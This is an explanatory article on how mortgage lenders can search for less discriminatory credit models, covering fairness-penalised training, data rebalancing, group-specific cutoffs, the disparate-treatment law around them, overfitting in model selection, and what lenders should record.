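| Model | AUC, without and with penalty | AIR without penalty | AIR with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, linear | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| National, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Los Angeles, linear | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
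| Los Angeles, nonlinear | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Merrill and colleagues conclude that the penalty can raise the AIR by more than 13 percent with no loss of accuracy. The improvement is probably real, but their table can't show that accuracy stayed the same, because they rounded every figure to the nearest 0.05. Two models with an AUC of "0.80" could differ by almost 0.05, ten times the difference in the lawsuit example, though they report that some penalized models matched the ordinary ones to the second decimal place. They picked the best models using the same test loans they used to report the results, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

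For pricing, the national linear model's standardized mean difference fell by 33 percent, from 0.30 to 0.20. The authors call this a 50 percent change because they divided by the new figure. The nonlinear Los Angeles model showed no improvement. None of the pricing models had data on market interest rates, so they are weak evidence of what a lender could achieve.

The authors describe the penalized underwriting models as small adjustments of the ordinary ones. That fits the linear national model, in which the credit score's share of total influence fell only from 59 to 57 percent. In the nonlinear model, which had the larger gain in AIR, it fell from 59 to 52 percent. The influence of wholesale lending, a sales channel, rose from about 1 to 6 percent. Training may have increased this input's influence because it helps to distinguish between groups and so can be used to bring their scores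 closer together. A lender should look for such shifts, because they are hard to justify as judgments about credit.

Unlike ordinary training, the penalty doesn't require repayment data, so a lender can include denied applicants when calculating it. If the lender has no record of an applicant's race, it can use estimated probabilities instead.

Developers can also change the training data instead of the loss. In *Developing a novel fair-loan-predictor through a multi-sensitive debiasing pipeline*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2021) split HMDA records into 27 groups by race, ethnicity and sex. They removed records from some groups and added artificial ones to others until every group had the same number of approvals and the same number of denials. They then deleted any record for which changing the applicant's race, ethnicity or sex changed a test model's prediction. Balancing the data this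 way makes half of all applications denials, so a lender would have to correct the resulting probabilities before applying a cutoff.

### Adjusting scores or cutoffs by group

The most direct method is to treat the groups differently after scoring. A lender could deny white applicants whose predicted default risk is above 8 percent and Black applicants whose risk is above 10 percent, or add points to every Black applicant's score. The lender can produce any approval rates it wants this way without retraining the model.

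Using a looser risk cutoff for Black applicants is also disparate treatment. A white applicant with a 9 percent risk would get the loan if he were Black and had the same application. The lender's good intentions don't change this, since both federal statutes protect white applicants too. Loosening the cutoff for everyone is lawful and may also narrow the gap, but the lender then takes on more risk.

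### Is the search itself discriminatory?

The other methods give every applicant the same formula and the same cutoff, but they still involve race at some stage.

| Method | Race in training? | Race in decisions? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping or replacing inputs | No | No | Low |
| Comparing many models | No | No | Low, but some lenders worry about repeated testing |
| Penalty or rebalanced data | Yes | No | Disputed |
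| Different scores or cutoffs by group | Sometimes | Yes | High |

Opponents argue that a lender that picks a model because it approves more Black applicants has made a choice based on race, even if race is not an input to the model. In the lawsuit example, switching models would help 38 Black applicants, but 38 white applicants would lose their loans. Those white applicants could say they lost out because the lender wanted a different racial result. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument against New Jersey's rule.

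The main reply is that measuring a policy's effect on each group is different from treating individuals differently by race. Disparate impact law requires this measurement, since nobody can tell whether an alternative is less discriminatory without it. If the measurement were illegal, a lender could not obey the law. The white applicants also had no right to the old model, particularly if its advantage for them came from an input that the lender didn't need.

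Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern, but it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Searching for a less discriminatory model before adopting one looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. Replacing a model after applicants have relied on its decisions would be legally riskier.

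The reply is strongest when a lender removes an unnecessary input. It is weaker when a lender trains with a penalty, because race then helps set every weight in the formula. The CFPB's 2026 rule adds to the risk of using a penalty, because a court might treat an input as a proxy for race if its weight rose only because of the penalty.

Many lenders had become cautious before the rule changed. People in the industry told Black and colleagues that they did not think they could use demographic data to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Some lenders hid the test results from developers, who learned only that they had to change a model, not how. One lender let developers run an automatic bias check that concealed applicants' race, but limited the number of runs because its lawyer feared that someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information.

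These barriers reduce one legal risk but make the search worse. Some lenders have begun to adopt a reasonable compromise: they let the developers build the most accurate model first, then start a separate, documented search for alternatives.

### Gains that disappear on new data

A search can find a model that only appears to have a smaller gap. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true AIR of 0.80, and a lender tests each on 500 Black applicants and 5,000 white ones. Each measured AIR would have a standard error of about 0.027. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would have a measured AIR of about 0.87. Candidates tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the best measured AIR is usually overstated by less than this, but the overstatement grows with the number of candidates.

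To fix this, the lender should divide the data into three parts. It trains the candidate models on the first, chooses among them with the second, and uses the third only once, to measure the chosen model. If the AIR is 0.87 on the second part and 0.81 on the third, the lender should report 0.81.

The problem is worse in court, because each side may already have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who applied later. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no racial gap among the new applicants, but it would be useless for lending. Good figures on known data therefore can't prove that an alternative is better. A court also has to ask whether the alternative would work on new applicants, and should be more skeptical if it is much more complex than the lender's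 model.

Laufer and colleagues would judge a lender's past choice only on the data it had at the time, so that a borrower can't pick whichever of two similar models happened to do better later. The newer data are also valuable for deciding which model the lender should use from now on.

A real gain in fairness can also shrink when the applicants change. In the Boston simulation, the same model gave racial groups similar predictions in more rural areas but quite different ones in Suffolk County, which includes the city. A lender that expands into a new market should measure the gap between groups again. Regulators could compare lenders more fairly by testing all their models on the same population, and could keep its records secret so that lenders can't tune their models to it.

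### What to document

One lender's lawyer told Black and colleagues that the lender documents its searches to show regulators "we've done our homework". Useful records would include:

- the target, the measure of disparity and the acceptable loss of accuracy, all chosen before the search
- every candidate model, including the rejected ones, with its inputs, settings and random starting values
- who had access to race data, at what stage, and how many times they tested for disparities
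- the results on the selection data and on the final test data, with margins of error
- which protected groups the lender tested, since many test only for race and sex
- why the lender chose the final model, and who approved it

The records can also help a borrower in court, and one lawyer said that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk. But a lender without records will struggle to show that it used race only to compare models, or that the alternative a borrower proposes was not available at the time.

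No list can settle how long to search, because another round of training might always produce a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers statistical tools for estimating the value of further searching, which a firm can use to show that it searched enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test of whether a better model exists, meaning one that is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these ways. The test assumes there is none. If the data don't contradict that assumption, the lender has some support for its model but no proof, since a small sample may contain too little evidence of a better one.
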